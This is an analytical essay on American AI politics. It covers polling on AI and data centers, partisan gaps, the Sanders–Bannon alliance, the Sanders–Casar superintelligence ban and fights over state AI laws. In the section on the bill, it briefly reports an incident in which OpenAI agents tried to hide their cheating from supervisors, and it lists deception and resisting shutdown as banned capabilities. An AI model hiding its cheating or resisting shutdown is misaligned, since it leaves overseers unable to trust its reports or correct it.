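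The September poll also asked how concerned people were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Some 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser reads the 73 per cent total as a majority who believe the risk exists. That is reasonable, but people can accept that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking it very unlikely. Being somewhat concerned about that possibility is a much weaker position than Hubinger's estimate of more than one chance in ten within a decade.

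### The companies

Quinnipiac came closest to testing for AI populism when it asked in March whether those leading AI's development were "people or organizations that represent your interests". Five per cent said yes, 47 per cent said no and 46 per cent said they didn't know enough to say. Sanders quoted only the 5 per cent, which implies that everyone else opposed the industry, though about half of them had no opinion. He could reply that distrust grows with knowledge. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64 per cent said its leaders did not represent them, compared with 29 per cent of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

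Other polls give much higher figures for distrust. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports an online poll of 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025. Asked whether they trusted the technology companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety", 70 per cent of respondents said they distrusted them and 12 per cent said they trusted them. Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy group, so its sponsorship may explain the difference.

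Most of the difference disappears, however, once we set aside the people who didn't take a side:

- Quinnipiac: 47 ÷ (47 + 5) ≈ 90 per cent negative
- Demand Progress: 70 ÷ (70 + 12) ≈ 85 per cent negative

Among people with an opinion, the result from Quinnipiac, the independent pollster, was slightly worse for the industry. Quinnipiac also offered "don't know enough" as an answer, which made it easier to have no opinion. A sponsor can therefore change a headline figure substantially by choosing a different question, even with an honest sample.

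Sponsors also choose where to poll. In February, the AI Policy Institute, which promotes regulation, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states. It published the results as *New Polling*, with a headline about "battleground voters", whose views candidates most want to know. Independent polls also find majorities for more regulation, and they are a better starting point for judging the size of those majorities because the pollsters are not campaigning on the issue.

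Only 27 per cent of respondents to the Gallup–Bentley survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and hospitals with chatbots, and many people who distrust those businesses have no view of OpenAI.

### Data centers

Quinnipiac asked respondents whether they would "support or oppose the building of an AI data center in your community", and 65 per cent opposed it while 24 per cent supported it. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in Gallup's survey of 2 to 18 March, 71 per cent opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" for AI and 27 per cent favoured it.

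The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about data centers in roughly the same weeks as Gallup and found 49 per cent opposed, 22 points below Gallup's figure. Because pollsters' results differ so much, the safest way to follow the trend is to compare each pollster's results with its own earlier ones. Annenberg's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition reached 61 per cent in the summer, up 12 points in a few months. Respondents' broader views of AI did not change over that time, so something specific to data centers must have moved people, perhaps the news coverage or their electricity bills.

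Cost affects support for data centers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 per cent supported a data center and 28 per cent opposed it, with about a third taking neither side. Support fell to 23 per cent if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill. When Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of three possible reasons, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The list didn't include resentment of the billionaires behind the project, so we can't tell from the answers how many opponents were populists.

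More Americans oppose a data center in their own community than support a national halt to construction. Draeger (2026), in *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 60 per cent opposed a local data center, but found only a plurality for stopping construction across the country. Some local opponents would evidently accept data centers being built elsewhere.

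### Where Republicans and Democrats agree

In the table, the figures on speed are AP-NORC's from September, and all the others are Quinnipiac's from March.

| Opinion | All adults (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would not take a job with an AI program as supervisor | 80 | 84 | 78 | 6 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55 | 59 | 52 | 7 |
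| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 70 | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| Those leading AI do not represent my interests | 47 | 54 | 35 | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Oppose an AI data center in my community | 65 | 78 | 56 | 22 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74 | 88 | 59 | 29 |
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets | 51 | 72 | 27 | 45 |

The smallest gaps could be chance. Quinnipiac's margin of error is 3.3 points for the full sample, but margins grow as groups shrink. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone would be about 6 points:

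3.3 ÷ √0.3 ≈ 6

The margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size would be about 8.5 points (6 × √2), so the parties may not differ at all on harm in daily life or on AI supervisors. The agreement on supervisors fits Wooldridge's view that people mind losing control more than losing money.

Majorities of Republicans and Democrats agree on six of the eight questions. The exceptions are the question about AI companies, where 56 per cent of Republicans said they didn't know enough to judge, and the one about the military, where 56 per cent of Republicans supported letting AI choose targets. Large majorities of both parties told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI, but 49 per cent of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28 per cent of Republicans.

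Some polls find almost no gap between the parties on regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, describes support for more AI regulation as similar in both parties. Quinnipiac's result probably differs because its poll asked whether the government was doing enough. With Trump in the White House, a Republican who answers "no" is criticising his own side, whereas he can agree that AI needs more rules without finding fault with anyone.

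AP-NORC's results fit this explanation. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm. Sanders and Bannon differ over China in much the same way.

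### How the gap between the parties has changed

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried. In Pew's surveys, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023. The parties were nearly level in 2025, at 50 and 51 per cent (Pew Research Center, 2025). In June 2026 the figures were 49 per cent for Republicans and 56 per cent for Democrats.

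YouGov found the same pattern on a more extreme fear, that AI will end humanity. The share of liberals who worried about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent (YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). In another YouGov poll, conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

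Democrats and Republicans may have diverged over the summer on the speed of AI development. YouGov's *More expect AI to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) covers a poll from 29 May to 1 June, in which 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures four months later were 76 and 54 per cent. The two organisations recruit people differently, which may explain part of the change. But between the two polls Trump told the country that the warnings about AI were exaggerated, and Republican voters often follow him on issues they have not thought much about.

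Leaders of the two sides began to campaign jointly in 2026, when their voters were already moving apart. This complicates the idea that anger at AI is bringing the parties together. Almost all the recent change is among Democrats. Pew's figure for Republicans barely moved between 2025 and 2026, so the growing gap does not show that Republicans have lost interest.

### How much people care

An Ipsos poll from before the midterms shows the difference between voters' opinions on an issue and its salience, which is how much it matters to them when they choose a candidate. Tokenfeed's *AI is eating jobs. Voters have other things on their mind*, a secondhand summary of the poll, reports that more than 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted development to slow down. But when people said in their own words what was on their minds, AI and data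 centers were not near the top.

Suppose 60 of every 100 voters want slower development, but only 5 (a number invented for this example) name AI among the issues that will decide their vote. A candidate who sides with the industry displeases 60 people but risks at most 5 votes. The actual loss would be smaller, because some of the 5 wouldn't have voted for that candidate anyway.

AP-NORC's September poll allows a similar calculation with real figures. Of every 1,000 adults, 640 thought AI was developing too fast. But only 230 trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 210 trusted the Republicans more, while 390 trusted neither party. If everyone with a preference had voted on AI alone, the Democrats would have gained just 20 votes per 1,000:

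230 − 210 = 20

The calculation leaves out individual candidates. A voter who trusts neither party could still back a Republican who breaks with Trump over AI, or choose between two Democrats in a primary. But it does show how a view that most people hold can have almost no effect on the balance between the parties. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier NBC News poll, of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, had found the same distrust of both parties. In that poll, 57 per cent thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite.

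The issue may have low salience partly because people expect AI to hurt somebody else. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to predict job losses in general, yet employed Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about their own jobs (24 and 26 per cent). Reich expects workers' losses to drive the politics of AI, but most workers were not yet worried about their own jobs. The share who were had risen from 21 per cent a year earlier.

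Data centers are the most likely exception. Gallup found that 48 per cent of Americans strongly opposed one in their area and only 7 per cent strongly favoured one, a much more lopsided result than on most questions about AI. By comparison, 17 per cent told Ipsos in October that AI was "extremely bad" for society. People may also care more once a developer picks a site near them, and a national sample includes few such people.

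### When two groups give the same answer

Polls can tell a politician whether a position would offend their own voters. On that test there is room for a left–right alliance, because a Republican who votes to restrict AI is agreeing with a majority of Republicans on most of these questions. But several majorities are not necessarily made up of the same people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 59 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation and 56 per cent opposed a local data center. The smallest possible overlap between those groups is

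59 + 56 − 100 = 15 per cent

The true overlap is probably much larger, since people who dislike one thing about AI tend to dislike others. But if we add harm in daily life and distrust of AI's leaders, the percentages no longer guarantee that any Republican holds all four views, and they don't guarantee it for Democrats either.

People who give the same poll answer can also want different remedies. Those who say there is "not enough regulation" may include someone who wants to ban superintelligence, someone who wants the president to approve each new model, and a parent who only wants chatbots kept away from children. Eight in ten adults want the government to protect workers from AI, but one may have in mind a tax on billionaires and another a ban on selling chips to China. The first would probably oppose the second's candidate on every other issue.

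The polls are much better evidence for local alliances against data centers than for a national alliance against AI, because a socialist and a Trump supporter who both oppose a local data center want the county board to reject it, whatever their reasons. To measure support for a national alliance, pollsters would have to ask Republicans whether they would vote for a Democrat who promised to restrain AI companies, and Democrats whether they would vote for a Republican who promised the same.

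## Whether Sanders and Bannon form an alliance

NPR called Sanders and Bannon's joint appearance a sign that AI was upending political alliances, although an updated version of its story added that the two men's proposals were far apart. Emma Janssen was more doubtful in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have in common*, a New Republic newsletter item published the morning after the assembly. She found a real desire to take on the AI companies' owners, but no clear way to turn it into action. The House members who opened the conference disagreed over how to regulate AI, even though the audience repeatedly applauded Casar, who wanted to ban any system too powerful for humans to control. The American Federation of Teachers, whose president spoke at the assembly, sponsored the newsletter that day, so Janssen had no obvious reason to play the event down.

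Both readings can be right, because "alliance" can mean anything from sharing a grievance to building a new party.

### Five degrees of alliance

It helps to separate five degrees of alliance, each of which needs different evidence:

1. Same complaint: both sides blame the same people for the same harms. Speeches and interviews are enough to establish this.
2. Same stage: they appear at the same public events and put up with criticism from their own side for doing so.
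3. Blocking coalition: they vote or campaign to stop the same thing, without agreeing on what should replace it. The best evidence is a proposal they have defeated.
4. Shared programme: they support the same law or order, including who would enforce it. A bill with sponsors from both parties would be good evidence.
5. Realignment: voters and groups change which party they support, and the change outlasts a single election.

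The list is ordered from least to most commitment, but allies do not have to follow that order. Senators, for example, can block a bill together without sharing a platform.

Sanders and Bannon have the same complaint. In late 2025 Bannon said that the "broligarchs" were so widely detested that they "unite the populist left and right", according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. Donald Kendal, who is further inside the conservative establishment at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that an article by Sanders on AI sounded like something he could have written himself. He shared Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies. But he was reluctant to call for new regulation, and suspected that he and Sanders would quickly disagree on solutions.

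They also meet the test of sharing a stage, though they spoke separately, and each publicly acknowledged working alongside the other. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk" and said that the two had very different opinions of Trump but were trying to rise above partisanship. Sanders had already told the *Wall Street Journal* that politics always produced "strange coalitions" and that many people on the right shared his concerns on this issue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. The same article also attributes the remark about coalitions to Bannon, but the fuller version is Sanders's.

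### What the two men want

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| New data centers | National moratorium until Congress passes an AI law | Supports the same moratorium |
| Jobs | Plan for displaced workers and share the gains | Protect American workers from AI and from foreign competition |
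| China | Treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Cut China off from American AI technology first |
| Immigration and skilled visas | Against mass deportation; reform skilled visas | For mass deportation; abolish the main skilled visa |
| Who should act | Congress | The president |
| Who should benefit | The public, through a fund that owns AI stock | Taxpayers should not carry the companies' risks |

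Sanders and Bannon are closest on superintelligence and data centers. In October 2025 Bannon signed a Future of Life Institute statement that called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Sanders later cited the statement in his data center bill. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, which is true of elected politicians, but Bannon had supported a conditional ban 11 months earlier. Since scientists are nowhere near such a consensus, a permanent ban and Bannon's conditional one would have the same effect for years.

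Sanders introduced the data center bill earlier in 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and Bannon has publicly backed it. The bill would halt building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a further condition that the law must expressly end the moratorium. Congress finds it much easier to do nothing than to pass a law, and its inaction now lets companies keep building. Under the moratorium, they would have to persuade Congress to act first.

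Sanders and Bannon agree that AI threatens jobs but disagree about the remedy. Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Sanders asked how the country could "throw millions of people out on the street" without planning for it. Sanders did not oppose the technology itself, but wanted to know how it could improve people's lives instead of only making billionaires richer. Bannon fears for many of the same workers, many of whom vote for Trump, but he also blames immigration for their difficulties.

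Sanders and Bannon have shared a complaint before, about skilled visas, but it didn't lead to a joint campaign. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign specialists, and technology companies use it heavily. When Elon Musk defended it around the new year of 2025, both men attacked it as a way to replace well-paid Americans with cheaper workers. But Sanders wanted to make the visa more expensive and raise its holders' wages, whereas Bannon wanted to abolish it. Both blamed the employers, but Bannon also wanted the foreign workers to leave, which is the difference John Judis describes between left-wing and right-wing populists. Bannon now says that if the country gets AI wrong, "none of that other stuff is going to matter", so he can set immigration aside while the two sides are only trying to stop something, but the disagreement would return as soon as they had to write a jobs policy.

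China divides them more sharply, though not quite as most reports suggest, since both would restrict exports of advanced chips. Sanders's data center bill would deny the chips to any country without laws to protect workers and the public from AI, and his superintelligence bill also provides for export controls. But China could escape Sanders's restrictions by passing suitable laws, and he also wants a treaty. Bannon told the assembly that the United States should "quarantine" its whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before it turned to regulation at home, as Curi reported. That might well rule out even events like the panel Sanders held in April, which Chinese researchers joined over the internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

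The order of these steps is a serious obstacle. If the United States began with Bannon's quarantine, China would have less reason to negotiate the treaty Sanders wants. Starting with Sanders's pause would stop American companies before anything had slowed their Chinese rivals, which is what most Republicans fear. Sanders tried to answer them with a conservative example, saying that Ronald Reagan had understood he must sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and negotiate a nuclear treaty. The comparison is a fair answer to people who think one cannot bargain with communists, but it is less helpful on verification. Inspectors could count missiles, but to verify an AI treaty they would have to find out what a data center's chips were computing.

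Their disagreement over who should act is partly about speed. Bannon told the assembly that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", which is surely true. An executive order would be faster but easier to undo. President Biden issued one in 2023 that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI developers report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An order also could not do everything in Sanders's bill, because a president's power over private companies depends on laws that Congress has already passed. Trump himself is the larger obstacle for Bannon. The day before the assembly he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax", and a week after it he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

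Sanders has a detailed plan for who should benefit from AI, while Bannon has mainly an objection. In June Sanders introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government owns on behalf of its citizens. According to NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent on their stock. The fund could send every American $1,000, and the public would have half the representation at each major company, enough to stop its owners from doing something harmful. Bannon complained at the assembly that AI executives wanted to "socialize all the risk", including through bailouts, and keep the profits for themselves. Someone who holds that view could support Sanders's fund, but could equally want the government to own nothing and let the companies fail.

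The fund is also in tension with the rest of Sanders's programme. If the public owned half of the AI industry, a ban on its most advanced products would reduce the value of the public's investment, and voters who expected a cheque might come to oppose the ban. Sanders could reply that the stake is meant to provide control, not income. But restraining an industry is often harder for a government that depends on its profits, as countries with state-owned oil companies have found.

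### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, eight days after the assembly. It is the most ambitious proposal from either side of the alliance. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both measures.

The ban covers two kinds of AI, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. One can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

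The word "match" makes the ban much wider than its title suggests. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that superintelligence usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could equal human reasoning. This ban would also cover systems that equal people. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. As the summary is worded, the ban could therefore cover a product already on sale, and the new department's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence.

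Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Some existing systems already do at least one of these things. In the summer's incident at OpenAI, the agents tried to hide their cheating from the people supervising them. The sponsors' summary seems milder, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting a shutdown command. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of 3 September, lists the ability to resist shutdown among the grounds for a ban. The difference matters greatly to the companies, because it determines whether they must repair such a model or withdraw it.

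The pause would last until the department was running and had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs.

The pause might last years if the new regulator took as long as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, after the financial crisis. It opened a year later and issued its main rule on mortgage lending in January 2013, two and a half years after the law passed. A Department of Artificial Intelligence might work faster in an emergency, but it would have to hire experts whom the companies can pay far more. The president would also choose its head. Trump could prolong the pause by leaving the post empty, or end it quickly by appointing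 someone who issued weak rules. Sanders's plan to go through Congress would therefore still leave much of the decision to the president, as Bannon's does.

People who break the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

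Their best argument for compulsion is that the companies have already promised something similar. They note in the announcement that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each undertook to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. However, each company would judge for itself whether that had happened. Casar said that no other industry works according to its own tolerance for risk, and that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison supports inspections and licences, which most businesses accept. It doesn't support the permanent ban on AI that is too capable, because food trucks face no similar restriction.

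Some of the bill's supporters work in the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that might turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as ignorant of the technology, but it does nothing to win the Republican votes the bill needed.

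### The fights over state AI laws

The strongest evidence that left and right can act together is from two fights over preemption before the assembly. A federal preemption law stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. AI companies want one because they would rather follow one set of rules than 50. Their critics reply that Congress has passed hardly any AI rules, so preemption would leave the companies with almost none.

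In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version. She withdrew from the deal about a day later, after objections from child safety groups, Democrats and conservatives. Bannon and his guests on *War Room* had been urging listeners to oppose any such ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and Sanders was among the 99.

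That margin makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he knew that he had lost, and so did others who would have accepted a compromise. The real contest was over a handful of Republicans. Their party held 53 seats, while the Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47. Removing the provision took 51 votes, so if every Democrat opposed it, the number of Republicans needed was

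51 − 47 = 4

Democrats could supply nearly all the votes, and the populist right only had to frighten a few Republicans. Bannon could help with that even though he holds no office.

The second attempt came that November, when House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard. Several Republican governors and members of both parties in Congress objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December. The White House also tried to act without Congress. AlterNet described a leaked draft order that would have tied federal funds to limits on AI regulation. On 11 December, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

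The dispute continued in 2026, and by September Bannon was rallying opposition to a newer White House AI strategy. The Jerusalem Post writes that the strategy "bans states from passing their own regulations". That overstates what a strategy can do, because a president cannot cancel state laws without a basis in federal law. California was still carrying out its own rules, and on 18 September its Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

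This record meets the test for a blocking coalition. Left and right defeated the same proposal twice in six months, the second time against the president's wishes. But the coalition was much wider than Sanders and Bannon, and many of its members were not AI populists. Some governors were defending their states' powers, and Blackburn was defending musicians. There is little sign that Sanders and Bannon coordinated. They campaigned in parallel, which was enough because everyone involved wanted the proposal defeated.

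### Bills that both sides would have to pass

Passing a law is harder than blocking one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic by which a minority can prevent a vote. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all 100 voted. With all 47 Democrats and independents in favour, the number of Republicans needed would have been

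- to pass a bill: 60 − 47 = 13
- to override a veto: 67 − 47 = 20

A coalition that needed four Republicans to defeat preemption would thus have needed 13 to pass a moratorium or a ban, and 20 if Trump vetoed it. A national halt to data centers is harder to achieve than it sounds because Congress would have to pass a new law to impose it.

Judging by support for the data center moratorium, an alliance was still far off. By early September, Sanders's version had no other sponsor in the Senate. Ocasio-Cortez's version had the support of 14 House Democrats, about one in fifteen, and no Republicans. Bannon and Sanders both support the bill, but Bannon has no vote in Congress, so his endorsement matters mainly if Republican members follow him.

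The Sanders–Casar bill has the same weakness, because both sponsors sit with the Democrats. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) presented it as a project of the party's left wing. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on far less sweeping measures. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

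Some people who might have worked with the other side declined to. Brendan Steinhauser, a former organiser in the conservative Tea Party movement, runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. His objection was not about China, since three weeks earlier he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI, a position closer to Sanders's than to Bannon's. This suggests that the ban's severity puts off some conservatives who would otherwise accept a treaty.

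Senator Warren's support for a pause made the idea more respectable among Democrats but did not win over Republicans. Even among Democrats, support was still limited. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Several became bolder in September, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, published a plan to regulate AI the day before the Sanders–Casar bill appeared. But Sanders still could not promise Bannon the Democratic Party's votes, and Bannon could not promise him the Republicans'.

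Proposals that did attract both parties asked much less of the companies. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish standards for using AI agents safely. The standards would be voluntary, as Common Dreams pointed out, and that helps to explain why it was easier to find a sponsor from each party.

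The Ratepayer Protection Act, the House bill on data centers and household energy costs, is a poor test of the alliance for a similar reason. A member who wants the country to build faster has good reason to vote for it, because people object less to a data center that doesn't raise their bills. Even a very large majority for the act would show only that both parties worry about electricity prices, not that they would agree to restrain the companies. Time was also short, as the House planned to leave Washington on 17 September until after the elections. Shepard and Birnbaum thought any AI proposal was unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

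Government approval of the most powerful models before release is the most promising basis for a shared programme, though it has attracted less comment than the superintelligence ban. Bannon and other Trump allies asked for it in their May letter to the president, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require it. The two sides differ over who should hold that power. Sanders thinks Trump understands very little about AI and would be reluctant to let him decide which models Americans may use. Conservatives fear giving the same power to a future Democratic president. Kendal, for example, warned against letting either corporations or governments build their own values into AI. An independent board with members from both parties might satisfy some of them, but Bannon would then have to accept legislation, which he thinks will take too long.

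### How far the alliance goes

Nothing in this record amounts to a realignment. Bannon wants Trump to stay in power and change his AI policy, while Sanders remains one of Trump's fiercest opponents. If Trump did what Bannon asked, he would probably strengthen his support among the voters Sanders hopes to win. The two men can work together only while both disagree with the leaders of the parties they usually support.

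On this evidence, Sanders and Bannon belong to a blocking coalition that has twice defeated preemption. It also has the beginnings of a shared programme on data centers and on approving models before release. NPR was right that the coalition crosses the usual party lines, and Janssen was right that it had not found a way to get a law passed. Republican sponsors for a moratorium or a compulsory approval scheme would be the clearest sign that it had become more than a blocking coalition.

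## Neighbours of both parties against data centers

An alliance against AI companies might also grow among neighbours who want to keep a data center out of their town. Paul Messersmith-Glavin, a longtime left-wing organiser, made the fullest case for this view in *Everybody Hates Data Centers*, which appeared on the news site Truthout and then in *In These Times* before the assembly. He described anarchists, union members, Indigenous campaigners and disgruntled Trump voters fighting the same data centers. He hoped that working together would turn some of the Trump voters' anger away from scapegoats and towards the powerful.

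Two days later, In These Times published Sanders's speech to the assembly as *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*. The introduction does not mention Bannon.

John Cassidy of *The New Yorker* said in an interview with Flanders (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt*, that technology executives had expected a political fight over lost jobs, but not one over data centers, and especially not one involving both parties.

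### Ypsilanti Township

Messersmith-Glavin's main example is Ypsilanti Township in Michigan, near the University of Michigan's campus in Ann Arbor. The university plans to build a $1.25 billion computing center there with Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists developed the first atomic bombs. Giella (2026) reported in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* that the center would draw 50 megawatts of power at first and perhaps 100 later. At full size it could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day. Gardner (2026) reported that taxpayers would provide $100 million of the funding.

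The university insists that this is not a data center. *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn't Really a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) describes leaflets telling residents that it was a "research computing center". Many residents care more about what the computers would do. Planet Detroit (2026) reported in February that Los Alamos had confirmed its part of the center would support nuclear weapons research, including simulations related to plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear bombs. In July the University of Michigan (2026) replied that the center would not produce or store nuclear weapons. Both statements can be true, because the center could run weapons simulations without producing or storing weapons.

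The Ypsilanti data center is an awkward test of AI populism because Big Tech would not own it. The builder is a public university, and its partner is a government laboratory. Even so, Nathan Kim, a member of the university's graduate employees' union, told Messersmith-Glavin that data centers had become an outlet for people's resentment of Big Tech, and that may well be how campaigners feel.

The campaign has no leader. Samantha Stewart, who lives in the township, knows of 17 working groups that meet regularly, and each decides for itself how to fight the project. The campaign is modelled on the "spokescouncil" used in the Occupy movement, in which small groups send delegates to make joint decisions. Everyone can also come to a large monthly meeting with food and child care. Members accept only a few rules, such as not condemning one another in public and not helping the police to prosecute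 one another. An opponent of nuclear weapons can therefore campaign alongside someone who wants to save a local park, without either adopting the other's reasons. But the rule about the police comes from the anarchist left and might put off conservatives.

Trump voters mostly have their own groups. When Stewart knocked on doors, she met many people with Trump signs in their yards who hated the project. She described her own group as "multiracial and very trans" and said it did not get on especially well with the Republicans but coordinated with them. Kim recalled an organising meeting in Augusta, in a barn with "Faith, Family, Freedom" over the door. Messersmith-Glavin quotes no Trump voter and does not explain what the coordination involves, so we have only the left's account, which describes little more than a coalition to block data centers.

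It is also probably lopsided. Washtenaw County, which includes the township, gave Kamala Harris about 70 per cent of its vote in 2024, so opponents could fill a meeting there without any Republicans. Howell Township, in the more conservative county to the north, is a better place to look for right-wing opposition. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* describes conservative farmers rising up against a data center there, and Planet Detroit reported in December 2025 that the developers had paused the $1 billion proposal. The farmers apparently learned to organise quickly, although Stewart thinks most Republicans lack organising experience.

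The Ypsilanti project is still going ahead. On 19 November the university's regents approved up to $785 million in construction costs (Allnutt, 2026, *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project*). The vote was 7 to 1. Michigan elects its regents in partisan statewide contests, and regents from both parties voted yes, so the dispute was more between residents and the university than between the parties. Paul Brown, who voted no, had complained in August that the university had not properly consulted the people most affected. University leaders first took part in a town hall on the project in September, as CBS News' *Ypsilanti Township residents oppose University of Michigan data center plan* reported, a month after confirming the site.

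Opponents have few legal powers to stop the project. Ypsilanti Township's board unanimously opposed it, but the township's *Data Center Information* explains that the university is exempt from local zoning and pays no property tax. In April the local utility authority's board voted for a 12-month pause on water and sewage services to new data centers. St. Clair (2026), in *Ypsilanti utility board halts University of Michigan nuclear weapons data center*, called this a temporary roadblock, which is more accurate than "halts" in the headline. Construction is not due to start until late 2027, so the pause could expire before the builders need any water.

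In June, Democrats in the Michigan House introduced a bill to take away the university's power to override local zoning. Republicans held the majority, so the bill needed their votes. Republican support for the bill would be much better evidence of an alliance than Trump signs in the yards of people who dislike the project.

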